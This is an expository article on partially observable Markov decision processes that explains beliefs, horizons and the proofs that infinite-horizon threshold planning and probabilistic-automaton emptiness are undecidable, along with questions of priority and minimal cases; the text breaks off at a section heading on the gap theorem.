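# Why infinite-horizon planning under partial observability is undecidable, and what that means for safety guarantees

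## Hidden states, beliefs, policies and time horizons

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is a mathematical model of an agent that acts in a world governed partly by chance, without seeing the world's true state. The agent could be a robot with a poor camera, a doctor treating a disease that shows only through its symptoms, or an engineer deciding when to stop a machine for inspection. Karl Johan Åström introduced the model in 1965, and Richard Smallwood and Edward Sondik developed early algorithms for it in 1973. Artificial intelligence researchers adopted it widely after Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, connected the older work to problems in their field.

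Planning in a POMDP means computing a good way to act from a complete description of the model. A computer can always do this when the task has a fixed deadline, though it may take a lot of computation. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 1999 that without a deadline, no algorithm can determine, for every POMDP, whether some way of acting succeeds with more than a given probability.

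### The model

An ordinary Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a finite set of states $S$, a finite set of actions $A$, and transition probabilities $T(s' \mid s,a)$, which give the chance that the world moves to state $s'$ when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and the chosen action, not on how the world reached the present state. In an MDP the agent sees the state before every choice, so even when it can't predict the result of an action, it always learns which state followed.

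In a POMDP, the agent cannot see the state. It sees only an observation $o$ from a finite set $\Omega$, which it receives with probability $O(o \mid s',a)$ after action $a$ has led to state $s'$. Spaan (2012), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, attributes the uncertainty to sensors that may be noisy, so that one state produces different readings, or limited, so that several states produce the same reading. A noisy face-recognition system, for example, might report person A when person B is standing there. The observation probabilities cover both cases. A sensor that is right 80% of the time is described by the probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and two states that look exactly alike produce the same observation with probability 1.

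If every state produces its own unique observation, the POMDP is just an MDP. At the other extreme, every state produces the same observation, which carries no information. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (1999) point out in *Decision-Theoretic Planning* that conditional plans are of no use to an agent in this blind condition, because it can only follow a fixed sequence of actions.

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. Since the agent cannot see the state, the rule can depend only on past actions and observations. Formally, a policy maps every such history to an action or to a probability distribution over actions.

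The planner has the entire model, including the exact probabilities, and the only thing the agent doesn't know is the current state. So none of the difficulties below come from having to learn the model.

### Beliefs and the Tiger problem

The agent can boil its history down to a belief, a probability distribution over the hidden states. Write $b(s)$ for the probability that the belief $b$ gives to state $s$. If the agent takes action $a$ and then observes $o$, Bayes' rule turns $b$ into a new belief $b'$:

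$$b'(s') = \frac{O(o \mid s',a)\,\sum_{s \in S} T(s' \mid s,a)\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid b,a)}$$

The sum carries the old belief forward through the transition probabilities. The factor in front of the sum weights each state by how likely $o$ is in that state. The denominator is the overall probability of observing $o$, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrated this with a toy example, the Tiger problem, which has since become a standard benchmark. An agent stands in front of two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. Opening the safe door earns 10 points, opening the tiger's door loses 100, and listening loses 1. Listening doesn't move the tiger, and the agent then hears a growl from the tiger's side with probability 0.85 and from the other side with 0.15. After the agent opens a door, the problem resets, with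 the tiger equally likely to be behind either door.

Suppose the agent starts with a belief of 0.5 that the tiger is on the left, listens, and hears a growl on the left. Nothing has moved, so the sum in the formula is simply the old belief:

$$\frac{0.85 \times 0.5}{0.85 \times 0.5 + 0.15 \times 0.5} = 0.85$$

A second growl on the left gives

$$\frac{0.85 \times 0.85}{0.85 \times 0.85 + 0.15 \times 0.15} = \frac{0.7225}{0.745} \approx 0.97$$

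and a third brings the belief to about 0.995. A growl on the right exactly cancels one on the left, so the order of the growls is irrelevant and only the lead of one side over the other counts. Each growl on the left multiplies the odds by 0.85/0.15, which is 17/3. If left growls lead by $d$, the belief that the tiger is on the left is therefore

$$\frac{1}{1 + (3/17)^d}$$

This is less than 1 for every value of $d$, however long the agent listens. With a lead of ten, it is about three parts in a hundred million below 1.

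If the agent has one action left and believes with probability $p$ that the tiger is on the left, opening the right-hand door earns $10p - 100(1-p)$ on average. This is better than the $-1$ for listening only if $p$ is above 0.9. After one growl, the agent's belief is 0.85, and opening the door would lose 6.5 points on average. After a second matching growl, it would gain about 6.7. Kaelbling and colleagues also computed the best policy for an agent that plays on without end, with later rewards counting for slightly less. That agent should listen until one side leads by two growls, then open the other door. When they lowered the accuracy of hearing to 0.65, the required lead rose to five.

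The example also shows why a best guess at the state cannot replace a belief. The most likely state is the same at beliefs of 0.85 and 0.97, but the right action is different.

### Why the past matters, and why the belief is enough

Spaan gives a small example, taken from earlier work by Singh and others, in which an agent without memory does badly. There are two states that look identical and two actions. In each state, one action switches the agent to the other state and earns 1 point, while the other leaves it in place and loses 1 point. The action that earns a point in one state loses a point in the other. Each reward counts 0.9 times as much as the one before it. An agent that could see the state would switch every time and collect 10 points in total. An agent that reacts only to what it currently sees always sees the same thing, so unless it chooses at random, it must repeat the same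 action forever. At best it gains a point on the first step and loses one on every later step, for a total of $-8$. If it tosses a coin at each step, it averages 0. An agent that remembers its last action can alternate between the two and get at least 8, even if its first action is wrong.

In that case one bit of memory recovers most of what is lost, but this doesn't hold in general. *Verification of indefinite-horizon POMDPs* (Bork, Junges and colleagues, 2020) works through a POMDP with nine states in which the best policy without memory reaches a marked state with probability 37/64, about 0.58. A policy that only distinguishes the first step from all later ones reaches it with probability about 0.64. Some policy achieves 0.65, but none achieves 0.70. The upper bound of 0.70 is hard to establish because it must hold for every policy, with any amount of memory.

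Even in a finite model, the relevant observations can lie arbitrarily far in the past. In the Tiger problem, the first growl counts exactly as much as the hundredth as evidence of where the tiger is. Hansen notes that an optimal infinite-horizon policy cannot always be represented as a finite-state controller, which is a policy whose memory has finitely many values.

An agent can store only its belief, rather than its whole history, without losing anything useful for planning. The belief is a sufficient statistic, meaning that two histories that lead to the same belief give the same probabilities of future outcomes, whatever the agent does next. This is true only if the transition and observation probabilities are correct. If they are wrong, the formula still produces a distribution, but it no longer gives the true probability of each state.

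Treating the belief itself as the state gives the belief MDP. Taking action $a$ in belief $b$ produces observation $o$ with probability $\Pr(o \mid b,a)$ and leads to the belief updated on $o$. The agent always knows its own belief, so this is a fully observed problem. Bork and colleagues state the theorem that its best success probability equals that of the original POMDP. A policy in the belief MDP needs no memory beyond the current belief.

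Even a small model can have infinitely many reachable beliefs. Each action has only finitely many possible observations, so each belief has finitely many successors, but the chain of successors can continue forever without repeating. In the Tiger problem, every integer $d$ gives a different value of the formula above, and the agent can reach all of these values by listening. Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) observe in *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* that the same is true of the episodic version, where opening a door ends the game. Some models do have only finitely many reachable beliefs, so an algorithm can go through them all. This happens, for example, when transitions and observations involve no chance and the only uncertainty is where the agent starts.

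### Horizons and objectives

The horizon is the number of steps over which the agent is judged. Boutilier and colleagues distinguish three kinds. In a finite-horizon problem, the number is fixed in advance, say at 50 steps. In an infinite-horizon problem, the agent runs forever and is judged on the whole run. In an indefinite-horizon problem, the task eventually ends, for instance when a robot delivers the coffee, but the number of steps isn't known in advance. Bork and colleagues use "indefinite horizon" for the question of whether the agent ever reaches a given set of states, with no deadline and no penalty for lateness.

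A deadline changes the best policy as well as the difficulty of finding it. With two steps left in the Tiger problem, the agent does best to listen first and open a door afterwards, however confident it is, because opening a door resets the problem and leaves the agent ignorant for its last move. An agent with an endless, discounted future always has the same expected time ahead of it, so its best policy does not depend on how many steps have passed.

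A deadline also makes the number of distinct plans finite. With four steps to go in the Tiger problem, a complete plan has to name an action for the start and for each possible sequence of one, two or three observations. That makes 15 choices among three actions, or about 14 million plans. A computer can evaluate every plan and pick the best. Practical algorithms are more efficient, but brute force is enough to show that the problem can be solved. An infinite run has infinitely many possible plans, so a computer can't check them all this way.

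Besides a horizon, the planner needs an objective. Five of them matter here. In the formulas, $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$.

- Reachability: maximise the probability of ever entering a given set of target states.
- Safety: maximise the probability of avoiding a given set of bad states for ever.
- Total reward: maximise the expected value of $r_0 + r_1 + r_2 + \dots$, which over an endless run may grow without limit unless the problem itself prevents it.
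- Average reward: maximise the long-run reward per step, the limit of $\frac{1}{n}(r_0 + \dots + r_{n-1})$ as $n$ grows.
- Discounted reward: maximise the expected value of $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is a fixed number below 1.

Discounting keeps the sum finite, and it can naturally be read as a probability $1-\gamma$ that the process breaks down after each step. But it suits some safety questions badly. Bork and colleagues object that it understates the probability of reaching a bad state after many steps. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a disaster at step 500 counts for less than a hundredth as much as the same disaster at the start.

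The reachability value of a POMDP is the smallest number that no policy's reachability probability exceeds. Sometimes no policy attains it. Suppose the target in the episodic Tiger problem is "the agent has opened the safe door". The agent can bring its probability of success as close to 1 as it likes by waiting for a longer lead before opening a door, so the value is 1. But no policy succeeds with probability exactly 1, because the agent is never certain when it opens a door, and it can't succeed without opening one.

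The threshold problem is to decide whether some policy achieves a value above a given number $\lambda$. A planner trying to reach a goal hopes such a policy exists, while a verifier hopes it doesn't. In verification, the target is a set of bad states, and the policy stands for whatever an adversary or a faulty component might do. Bork and colleagues mention an intruder trying to get into a protected building using only what the intruder can observe. The planner needs to find only one good policy, but the verifier has to show that no policy has a value above $\lambda$. Methods that search only policies with little memory, or only up to a deadline, cannot show this by themselves.

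### When the agent sees everything

If the agent sees the state, the reachability value is easy to compute. Let $x_s$ be the best probability of reaching the target from state $s$. It is 1 at the target, and anywhere else the agent picks the action with the best average prospects:

$$x_s = \max_{a \in A} \sum_{s' \in S} T(s' \mid s,a)\, x_{s'}$$

There is one unknown, $x_s$, for each state, and the solution is the smallest set of non-negative numbers such that $x_s$ is 1 at the target and, elsewhere, at least as large as the sum on the right for every action. This is a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem for which fast general methods exist. As Fijalkow and colleagues recall, an algorithm can therefore compute the value exactly in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the model. The best policy assigns one action to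 each state, so it needs no memory.

"Size" here means the number of states when each is listed individually. According to *Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards*, polynomial-time methods of this sort apply to many types of MDP in that explicit form. A model with 40 yes/no features has about a trillion states, so even listing them takes a lot of time and memory, but a large enough computer would finish.

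The same equation can be written for a POMDP with beliefs in place of states, but it then has an unknown for every reachable belief. There are often infinitely many of these, in which case no finite linear program can contain them all. A problem with infinitely many beliefs can still be solvable. The episodic Tiger problem is one example, and the short argument above was enough to find its value. Proving that no algorithm can find such an argument for every POMDP takes ideas from the theory of computation.

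### Problems that no algorithm solves

A decision problem is a family of yes/no questions, one for each possible input, such as "Is this whole number prime?" The problem is decidable if a single algorithm stops with the correct answer on every input, and undecidable if no such algorithm exists.

The classic undecidable problem is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program and input. The core of the proof is to suppose that a program $H$ always gives the right answer and derive a contradiction. One could then write another program, $D$, that takes the text of any program $P$ and uses $H$ to find out whether $P$ stops when its input is its own text. $D$ loops forever if $P$ stops, and stops otherwise. When run on its own text, $D$ would therefore stop exactly if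 it does not stop. This is impossible, so $H$ cannot exist.

An algorithm can, however, confirm that a program halts by running it until it stops. If the program runs forever, so does the algorithm, and it never returns a no. The halting problem is therefore semi-decidable, meaning that an algorithm can confirm every yes answer in finite time but may run forever when the answer is no. If a second algorithm could confirm every no answer, running the two side by side until one finished would decide the problem.

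The threshold problem for reachability in POMDPs is semi-decidable in this way. A search can compute the highest probability of reaching the target within one step, then two, then three, since each of these is a finite-horizon problem. These probabilities never decrease, and they converge to the reachability value. If that value is above $\lambda$, one of them eventually exceeds $\lambda$, and the search stops and answers yes. If the value is $\lambda$ or less, the search never stops, and an observer cannot tell whether a yes is still to come. This is awkward for verification, where the goal is to show that the answer is no.

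This shows only that one obvious method fails. To prove that every method fails, we use a reduction, which mechanically translates each question of one problem into a question of another with the same answer. Suppose an algorithm could decide whether a program ever prints "done". We could take any program, delete all its print commands, and make it print "done" at every exit. The altered program would print "done" exactly when the original stops, so the algorithm would decide the halting problem, and therefore it cannot exist. The translation has to start from the problem already known to be undecidable and end at the new one. For POMDPs, this means encoding the run of an arbitrary program in a finite table of states, actions and probabilities, so that a question about the program becomes a question about the best achievable probability.

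The threshold question is undecidable for POMDPs as a class, meaning that no single procedure can take any POMDP and always halt with the right answer. For any one POMDP, the question still has a definite answer, and someone may well be able to prove it, as with the Tiger problem.

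## Planning without observations and the proof that it is undecidable

The proof uses only blind POMDPs, in which every state produces the same observation. An algorithm that worked for every POMDP would also work for blind ones, so it is enough to show that no algorithm works for all blind POMDPs.

### Plans as words

A blind agent's plan is a fixed sequence of actions, and computer scientists call a finite sequence of symbols a word. Picking a word at random gives the agent no advantage, because its chance of success would be the average of the chances for the words it might pick, and at least one of those words does as well as the average.

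Michael Rabin had already studied such machines in 1963 and called them probabilistic automata. A probabilistic automaton has finitely many states, some of them marked as accepting, and reads a word one letter at a time. Each letter moves it to a new state at random, with probabilities that depend on the letter and the current state. It accepts the word if it is in an accepting state after the last letter, and $A(w)$ is the probability that it accepts the word $w$. Fijalkow (2017) points out in *Undecidability Results for Probabilistic Automata* that this is a blind POMDP whose actions are the letters.

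An automaton accepts a run only if the run is in an accepting state at the end of the word, while a visit to the target at any time is enough for reachability. To turn an automaton into a reachability problem, we therefore add an action "stop" that leads from every accepting state to the target and from every other state to a dead end. The agent then reaches the target with probability $A(w)$ if it plays $w$ and stops, and with probability 0 if it never stops. So some plan reaches the target with probability above $\lambda$ exactly when the automaton accepts some word with probability above $\lambda$.

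### Products of matrices

For each action $a$, let $M_a$ be the square matrix with entry $T(s' \mid s,a)$ in row $s$ and column $s'$. This matrix is called stochastic because it has no negative entries and each row adds up to 1. Let $\pi$ be the row of starting probabilities. A blind agent receives no observations, so its belief after a first action $a$ is $\pi M_a$, and each later action multiplies the belief by that action's matrix. Let $f$ be a column with a 1 for each accepting state and a 0 for every other state. The acceptance probability of the word $a_1 a_2 \dots a_m$ is $\pi M_{a_1} M_{a_2} \cdots M_{a_m} f$.

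The emptiness problem gives us the matrices, $\pi$ and $f$, all with rational entries, and asks whether there is a word such that

$$\pi M_{a_1} M_{a_2} \cdots M_{a_m} f > \lambda$$

The name refers to the set of words that the automaton accepts with probability above $\lambda$, which is empty if the answer is no. Rote (2024) surveys the known proofs in *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable* and notes that the problem is undecidable for every fixed $\lambda$ strictly between 0 and 1.

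If the start is certain and every matrix entry is 0 or 1, the problem is easy, because the automaton is always in one definite state and a search through the states shows whether it can reach an accepting one. Once the entries are fractions, the product can take infinitely many values. Matrix products have long been a source of undecidable problems. According to Rote (2025), in *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness Is Undecidable for a Fixed Automaton*, the first undecidable problem found outside logic and the theory of computing was about matrix products, and Markov published it in 1947.

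### Post's Correspondence Problem

The proof starts from a puzzle that Emil Post showed to be undecidable in 1946. We get a finite list of pairs of strings and have to find a non-empty sequence of pairs, with repeats allowed, such that the first strings joined together spell the same thing as the second strings joined together. Take these three pairs:

| Pair | First string | Second string |
|---|---|---|
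| 1 | 1 | 101 |
| 2 | 10 | 00 |
| 3 | 011 | 11 |

The order 1, 3, 2, 3 is a solution because the first strings, 1·011·10·011, and the second strings, 101·11·00·11, both join to form 101110011.

The puzzle is semi-decidable, since a search through ever longer sequences finds a match if there is one.

The Post correspondence problem is as hard as the halting problem because its pairs can simulate a program. A program's run is a series of snapshots, each a string that records the memory and the current instruction. The reduction chooses the pairs so that any match must contain the whole series in both rows. The opening pair puts the first snapshot in the second row only. The first row has to copy that snapshot to catch up, but each pair that copies a piece of it also adds the corresponding piece of the next snapshot to the second row. So the second row stays one snapshot ahead for as long as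 the program runs. Other pairs let the first row catch up, but they fit only a snapshot in which the program has halted. A match therefore exists exactly when the program halts.

### Turning strings into probabilities

We now need an automaton whose acceptance probabilities show whether the two rows match. To build one, we treat a string of binary digits as a fraction. For example, the string 1011 becomes 0.1011 in binary, which is $\frac12 + \frac18 + \frac1{16} = 0.6875$.

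Fijalkow gives an automaton that accepts a string with exactly this probability. It has three states, called "undecided", "yes" and "no" here, and only "yes" is accepting. The automaton starts undecided. At each digit, it stays undecided with probability 1/2. Otherwise it moves to "yes" if the digit is 1 or to "no" if the digit is 0, and stays there. The probability that it is still undecided when it reaches the $i$-th digit is $1/2^{i-1}$, so a 1 in that place adds $1/2^i$ to the probability of ending in "yes", which is the digit's value in the binary fraction.

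In the planning problem, the agent's actions are the pairs, so action 3 must process the whole string 011 in one step. From "undecided", it leads to "yes" with probability 3/8, to "no" with probability 1/2, and back to "undecided" with probability 1/8. If the agent plays 1 and then 3, the first action leads to "yes" with probability 1/2 and the second adds $\frac12 \times \frac38$, so the total is again 0.6875, the value of 1011.

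A second automaton of the same kind processes the second strings. For a sequence of actions, let $\varphi$ be the fraction spelled by the first strings and $\psi$ the fraction spelled by the second strings. The rows match exactly when $\varphi = \psi$, apart from a complication with zeros that we deal with below.

### Making a match the best outcome

The agent's success probability should be highest when $\varphi$ and $\psi$ are equal. *Probabilistic Automata on Finite words* (Gimbert and Oualhadj, 2010) achieves this in two steps, and Fijalkow later condensed them into half a page.

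In the first step, we exchange the accepting and non-accepting states of the second automaton, so that it accepts with probability $1-\psi$. Then we combine the two automata. A hidden coin toss at the start decides which of them runs, and the combined automaton accepts with probability

$$A = \tfrac12\varphi + \tfrac12(1-\psi) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12(\varphi - \psi)$$

This equals 1/2 exactly when $\varphi = \psi$. But the threshold problem is only to decide whether a probability is above some number, and when $\varphi \neq \psi$ the probability can be either above or below 1/2.

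The second step gets round this with two copies of the combined automaton, which read the same word but toss their own coins. The new automaton accepts if the first copy accepts and the second doesn't. The copies are independent, so this happens with probability

$$A(1-A) = \tfrac14 - \tfrac14(\varphi-\psi)^2$$

The square is never negative, so the probability is at most 1/4 and reaches 1/4 only if $\varphi = \psi$. In the example, it comes out as follows:

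| Order | First row | Second row | $\varphi$ | $\psi$ | $A$ | $A(1-A)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 00 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.1875 |
| 1 | 1 | 101 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.4375 | 0.24609 |
| 1, 3 | 1011 | 10111 | 0.6875 | 0.71875 | 0.484375 | 0.24976 |
| 1, 3, 2, 3 | 101110011 | 101110011 | 0.72461 | 0.72461 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

With the order 1, 3, the two rows match until the first one ends, but the second has one more digit. The acceptance probability is only about 0.00024 below 1/4. Longer orders that nearly match can bring it much closer.

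### Zeros, the empty plan and strict inequality

The construction as it stands has three faults.

The order 1, 3, 2 produces 101110 in the first row and 1011100 in the second. These strings differ but represent the same binary fraction, because a zero at the end doesn't change its value. The automaton would therefore wrongly treat them as a match. Rote fixes this by inserting a 1 after every digit of every string before building the automaton, so that 10 becomes 1101. Every string then ends in 1, so different strings have different values.

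The second fault is that an agent that does nothing also gets 1/4. With no actions, $\varphi$ and $\psi$ are both 0 and therefore equal, but Post's problem requires at least one pair. We can rule this out by adding a new, non-accepting start state, from which the first action carries out the coin tosses and the first move together. Rote points out that Gimbert and Oualhadj overlooked the empty sequence, as did Fijalkow.

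The third fault takes more work to fix. The proof so far shows that no algorithm can decide whether some word reaches 1/4. The threshold problem is whether some word gets *above* the threshold, and in this automaton no word gets above 1/4. Fijalkow argues that if "at least" and "exactly equal" are both undecidable, then "greater than" must be undecidable too. Rote calls this argument invalid, and this automaton is a counterexample, because the answer to the "greater than" question is always no, which makes it trivially decidable.

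The repair, which goes back to Nasu and Honda, is to add a bonus too small to turn a mismatch into a success. Let $L$ be the length of the longest string in any pair. After $m$ actions, $\varphi$ and $\psi$ are both whole multiples of $2^{-Lm}$, so if they differ, they differ by at least that much. With a mismatch, $A(1-A)$ is therefore at least $\frac14 \cdot 4^{-Lm}$ below 1/4.

Now build a larger automaton that runs the old one with probability 1/2. With probability 1/8, it starts in an extra accepting state instead, where each action keeps it with probability $4^{-L}$ and otherwise sends it to a dead end. With the remaining 3/8, it goes to the dead end at once. The acceptance probability after $m$ actions is

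$$\tfrac12 A(1-A) + \tfrac18 \cdot 4^{-Lm}$$

If there is a match, the first term is exactly 1/8 and the bonus raises the total above 1/8. Without a match, the first term is at most $\frac18 - \frac18 \cdot 4^{-Lm}$, so the bonus cannot raise the total above 1/8. In the example, inserting the extra 1s makes $L$ equal to 6, and the total for the winning four-action plan exceeds 1/8 by about $4 \times 10^{-16}$.

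Given any program, we can write down the corresponding pairs, and from them a blind POMDP in which some plan succeeds with probability above 1/8 exactly when the program halts. An algorithm for the threshold problem would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such algorithm exists. To get another rational threshold, we let the automaton accept or reject at the start with some fixed probability.

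It follows that no algorithm can calculate, for every POMDP, a number of steps within which some plan must get above the threshold if any plan ever does. With such an algorithm, we could decide whether a successful plan exists by trying every plan up to that length, but this problem is undecidable.

Fijalkow recalls that an algorithm can check in polynomial time whether two probabilistic automata give the same probability to *every* word, a result that Schützenberger obtained in 1961 and Tzeng again in 1992. If the automata differ at all, they differ on some word shorter than their combined number of states, so a search for a difference can stop at that length. A search for *some* word on which $\varphi$ and $\psi$ agree has no such limit.

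### A second proof, with coins and counters

Anne Condon and Richard Lipton found a quite different proof in 1989 while studying interactive proofs, in which a prover with unlimited power tries to convince a verifier with very little memory. Lipton announced the result that March in a technical report, *Recursively Enumerable Languages Have Finite State Interactive Proofs* (Lipton, 1989). The full argument is in *On the Complexity of Space Bounded Interactive Proofs* (Condon and Lipton, 2005), a later manuscript of their conference paper. In planning terms, the blind agent is the prover and the automaton is the verifier. The agent's plan is a written record of a program's run, and the automaton accepts with high probability only if the record is genuine.

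The programs here run on a counter machine, whose only memory is its current instruction and a set of counters holding whole numbers. At each step, it can test whether a counter is zero and then raise or lower it by 1. Marvin Minsky showed in 1961 that two counters are enough to do anything a computer can do. For each step, the record lists the first counter's value as a row of 0s, the second's as a row of 1s, and the current instruction. An automaton can easily check that the instructions follow one another correctly, but it can't directly check that the counter values do, because they can grow to any size and the automaton has only a fixed number of states.

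The automaton has to rely on coins instead. Suppose it reads $i$ letters a followed by $j$ letters b and has to test whether $i = j$. In Rote's version, it uses four fair coins. It tosses the red coin twice for each a, the orange coin twice for each b, and the blue and green coins once each for every letter of either kind. It only has to keep track of which coins have come up heads every time. If $i = j$, each coin is tossed $2i$ times, so red or orange is just as likely to come up heads every time as blue or green.

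Now suppose $i = 10$ and $j = 22$. The red coin gets only 20 tosses, so it comes up heads every time with probability $2^{-20}$. The blue and green coins get 32 tosses each, and the chance that at least one of them comes up heads every time is at most $2 \times 2^{-32}$, or $2^{-31}$. An unbroken run of heads for red or orange is at least $2^{11}$, or 2,048, times as likely. The advantage is smaller when $i$ and $j$ are closer together, so the automaton also counts both modulo 12, which detects any difference that isn't a multiple of 12.

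Almost always, no coin has an unbroken run and the test gives no result. When exactly one side has a run, the automaton takes a run of blue or green as a sign that the numbers are equal, and a run of red or orange as a sign that they differ. It runs this test on every pair of successive counter values in the record, allowing for steps that add or subtract 1. It judges the record correct if every comparison indicates "equal" and faulty if every comparison indicates "different". A correct record is equally likely to get either verdict, but a faulty record is at least 2,048 times as likely to be judged faulty as correct.

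Both verdicts are extremely rare, so the agent has to submit its record many times. The automaton accepts at the first "correct" verdict but rejects if ten "faulty" verdicts come first. If the program halts, the agent can keep submitting the genuine record, and ten "faulty" verdicts come first with probability 1/1,024. With enough repetitions, the automaton accepts with probability above 0.99. If the program never halts, every completed record is a fake, and no plan succeeds with probability above 0.01. Some plan therefore succeeds with probability above 1/2 exactly when the program halts. The wide gap between the two cases also makes it possible to prove that no algorithm can approximate the value. The matching proof has no such gap.

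The successful plans are extremely long. Rote estimates that the record of a run of $m$ steps must be repeated about $5 \cdot 4^{m^2}$ times. For a program that halts after ten steps, that is about $8 \times 10^{60}$ copies.

The two proofs encode the program in different parts of the model. The matching proof encodes it in the strings, and so in the digits of the transition probabilities, which keeps the number of states the same however complicated the program is. Condon and Lipton's automaton needs only two actions, and Rote shows that fair coins suffice, so that every transition probability is 0, 1/2 or 1. But the number of states grows with the program, and a naive version of the equality test alone has 388 states, which Rote reduced to 173. Planning can therefore be undecidable without finely tuned probabilities or without many states, though neither proof achieves both at once.

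Gimbert and Oualhadj proved that the emptiness problem remains undecidable even for automata with only two probabilistic transitions. In a later note, Fijalkow, Gimbert and Oualhadj showed how to simulate any probabilistic automaton with one that has a single probabilistic transition. They used this to prove that, even for automata with one such transition, no algorithm can decide whether acceptance probabilities come arbitrarily close to a given number.

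### Who proved it first

Researchers, including Fijalkow, usually credit the theorem to Azaria Paz, whose monograph on probabilistic automata appeared in 1971. But Rote traced it to a 1969 paper by Masakazu Nasu and Namio Honda, which Paz acknowledged in his bibliographical notes, though not very specifically. Their proof also starts from Post's problem, but uses a long series of lemmas about the languages that probabilistic automata can recognise. Paz condensed the proof and never mentioned Post's problem by name. Volker Claus gave a much simpler version in a German textbook, also in 1971, and credited Nasu and Honda properly.

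Nasu and Honda tested for equality with a mixture of three automata instead of a product of two. They used the identity

$$\tfrac12\varphi\psi + \tfrac14(1-\varphi^2) + \tfrac14(1-\psi^2) = \tfrac12 - \tfrac14(\varphi-\psi)^2$$

The right-hand side again has its maximum exactly at a match. Nasu and Honda credited the key ideas for this test to Matuura, Inagaki and Hukumura. Rote thinks Gimbert and Oualhadj's two steps are conceptually simpler.

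Gimbert and Oualhadj attributed the first part of their proof to a short paper that Alberto Bertoni presented in 1974, and Fijalkow describes the whole argument as Bertoni's. Rote disagrees, because Bertoni used the mixture $\frac12\varphi + \frac12(1-\psi)$ to prove a different result, that no algorithm can decide whether an automaton's acceptance probabilities all keep some minimum distance from 1/2. The instances of Post's problem in his paper are built never to have a finite match, so they can't encode the question of whether one exists.

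In 1981, Claus published another proof, which multiplies matrices of whole numbers and converts them to stochastic matrices only at the end. This proof was forgotten, and later researchers rediscovered parts of it. Blondel and Tsitsiklis wrote in 2000 that they had found no complete proof of the theorem in print. Condon and Lipton had published only a sketch. Madani, Hanks and Condon published the details in 2003, when they used the theorem to prove results about planning with rewards.

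None of this casts doubt on the theorem, because the proofs are independent enough that an error in one wouldn't invalidate the others. But a reader who follows a citation to Paz or Bertoni may not find a proof there.

### How small an undecidable case can be

Undecidability does not require an enormous model. Claus studied how large a model must be for it to arise in 1981, and the bounds have come down a good deal since. A "case" here is a family of automata with a fixed number of states and actions, in which some of the other numbers vary.

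| States | Actions | What varies | Threshold | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 5 | transition probabilities | 1/9 | Claus, with Neary's pairs |
| 20 | 2 | transition probabilities | 1/20 | Hirvensalo, with Neary's pairs |
| 7 | 4 | transition and starting probabilities | 1/7 | Rote |
| 18 | 2 | transition and starting probabilities | 1/18 | Rote |
| 7 | 6 | starting probabilities | 1/7 | Rote |
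| 28 | 2 | starting probabilities | 1/28 | Rote |

The counts are for automata. Turning one into a reachability problem with the "stop" action adds one action and two states.

The first four rows depend on Turlough Neary's 2015 theorem that Post's problem is already undecidable with five pairs. In the full version of *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable for a Fixed Automaton*, Rote (2024) found an error in Neary's proof. Neary had claimed that a certain block of four 1s could not occur in the middle of a match, but his own examples contradict this. Rote repaired the proof by making the block longer, which leaves the number of pairs at five.

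The last two rows are the most surprising because the automaton is fixed. For one particular set of six 7-by-7 matrices, no algorithm can decide from the starting probabilities whether some word has an acceptance probability above 1/7. (Rote mentions five actions in the abstract but uses six in the theorem and proof.) In planning terms, the world and its dynamics are fixed and fully known, and only the agent's initial belief varies.

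To get this result, Rote uses a version of Post's problem by Matiyasevich and Sénizergues with seven pairs, where every match has to begin with the same pair. Halava, Harju and Hirvensalo noticed in 2007 that the problem stays undecidable even if everything is fixed except one string of this opening pair. Since the agent's first action is forced, Rote carries it out in advance and uses the resulting belief as the starting distribution. The other six pairs become the six fixed actions. The program is now encoded in the digits of the initial belief instead of in the transition probabilities.

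The acceptance probabilities in this automaton hardly differ. Each of the six matrices gives 99% of its weight to a uniformly random jump to one of the seven states. Whatever the agent does, its belief soon becomes almost uniform, so the probability of being in the single accepting state is very close to 1/7. After ten actions, it differs from 1/7 by less than $10^{-20}$. All long plans are equally good for any practical purpose, and no algorithm can decide whether one of them exceeds 1/7 by a margin too small to measure. In Condon and Lipton's automata, the best plans succeed either almost always or almost never, so undecidability there does not depend on such tiny margins.

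## Why the answer cannot be approximated either

The matching proof shows that the exact question is undecidable, but it leaves open whether an algorithm could approximate the reachability value. In the proof's automata, a successful plan beats the threshold by a tiny margin, about $4 \times 10^{-16}$ in the worked example, which is too small to matter in practice. Someone who wants to know how likely a robot is to finish its task would be happy with an answer that is right to within 0.05.

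A theorem from 1963 seems to support this. Rabin called a threshold an isolated cut-point if no word has an acceptance probability within some distance $\varepsilon$ of it, and he proved that an automaton with such a threshold is equivalent to a deterministic one. If we know $\varepsilon$, we can also decide the emptiness problem. Two beliefs that are close enough give acceptance probabilities less than $2\varepsilon$ apart whatever the agent does next, so those probabilities can't be on opposite sides of the threshold. Only a limited number of beliefs can all be farther apart than this, so in a long enough word the agent must come back close to an earlier belief. We can then cut out the actions in between without moving the word across the threshold. This gives a maximum length for the shortest word above the threshold, and a search up to that length settles the question.

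The isolation condition applies to every word, and Bertoni showed in the 1970s that no algorithm can check it. According to Chadha, Sistla and Viswanathan in *Emptiness Under Isolation and the Value Problem for Hierarchical Probabilistic Automata*, nobody knew as of 2017 whether the emptiness problem is decidable when the threshold is guaranteed to be isolated but the size of the gap isn't given.

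For approximation, we would want to be able to decide the problem under a weaker condition, where the best achievable probability is either high or low but individual plans can fall anywhere in between. The problem is undecidable under this condition, however wide the gap between high and low.

### The gap theorem

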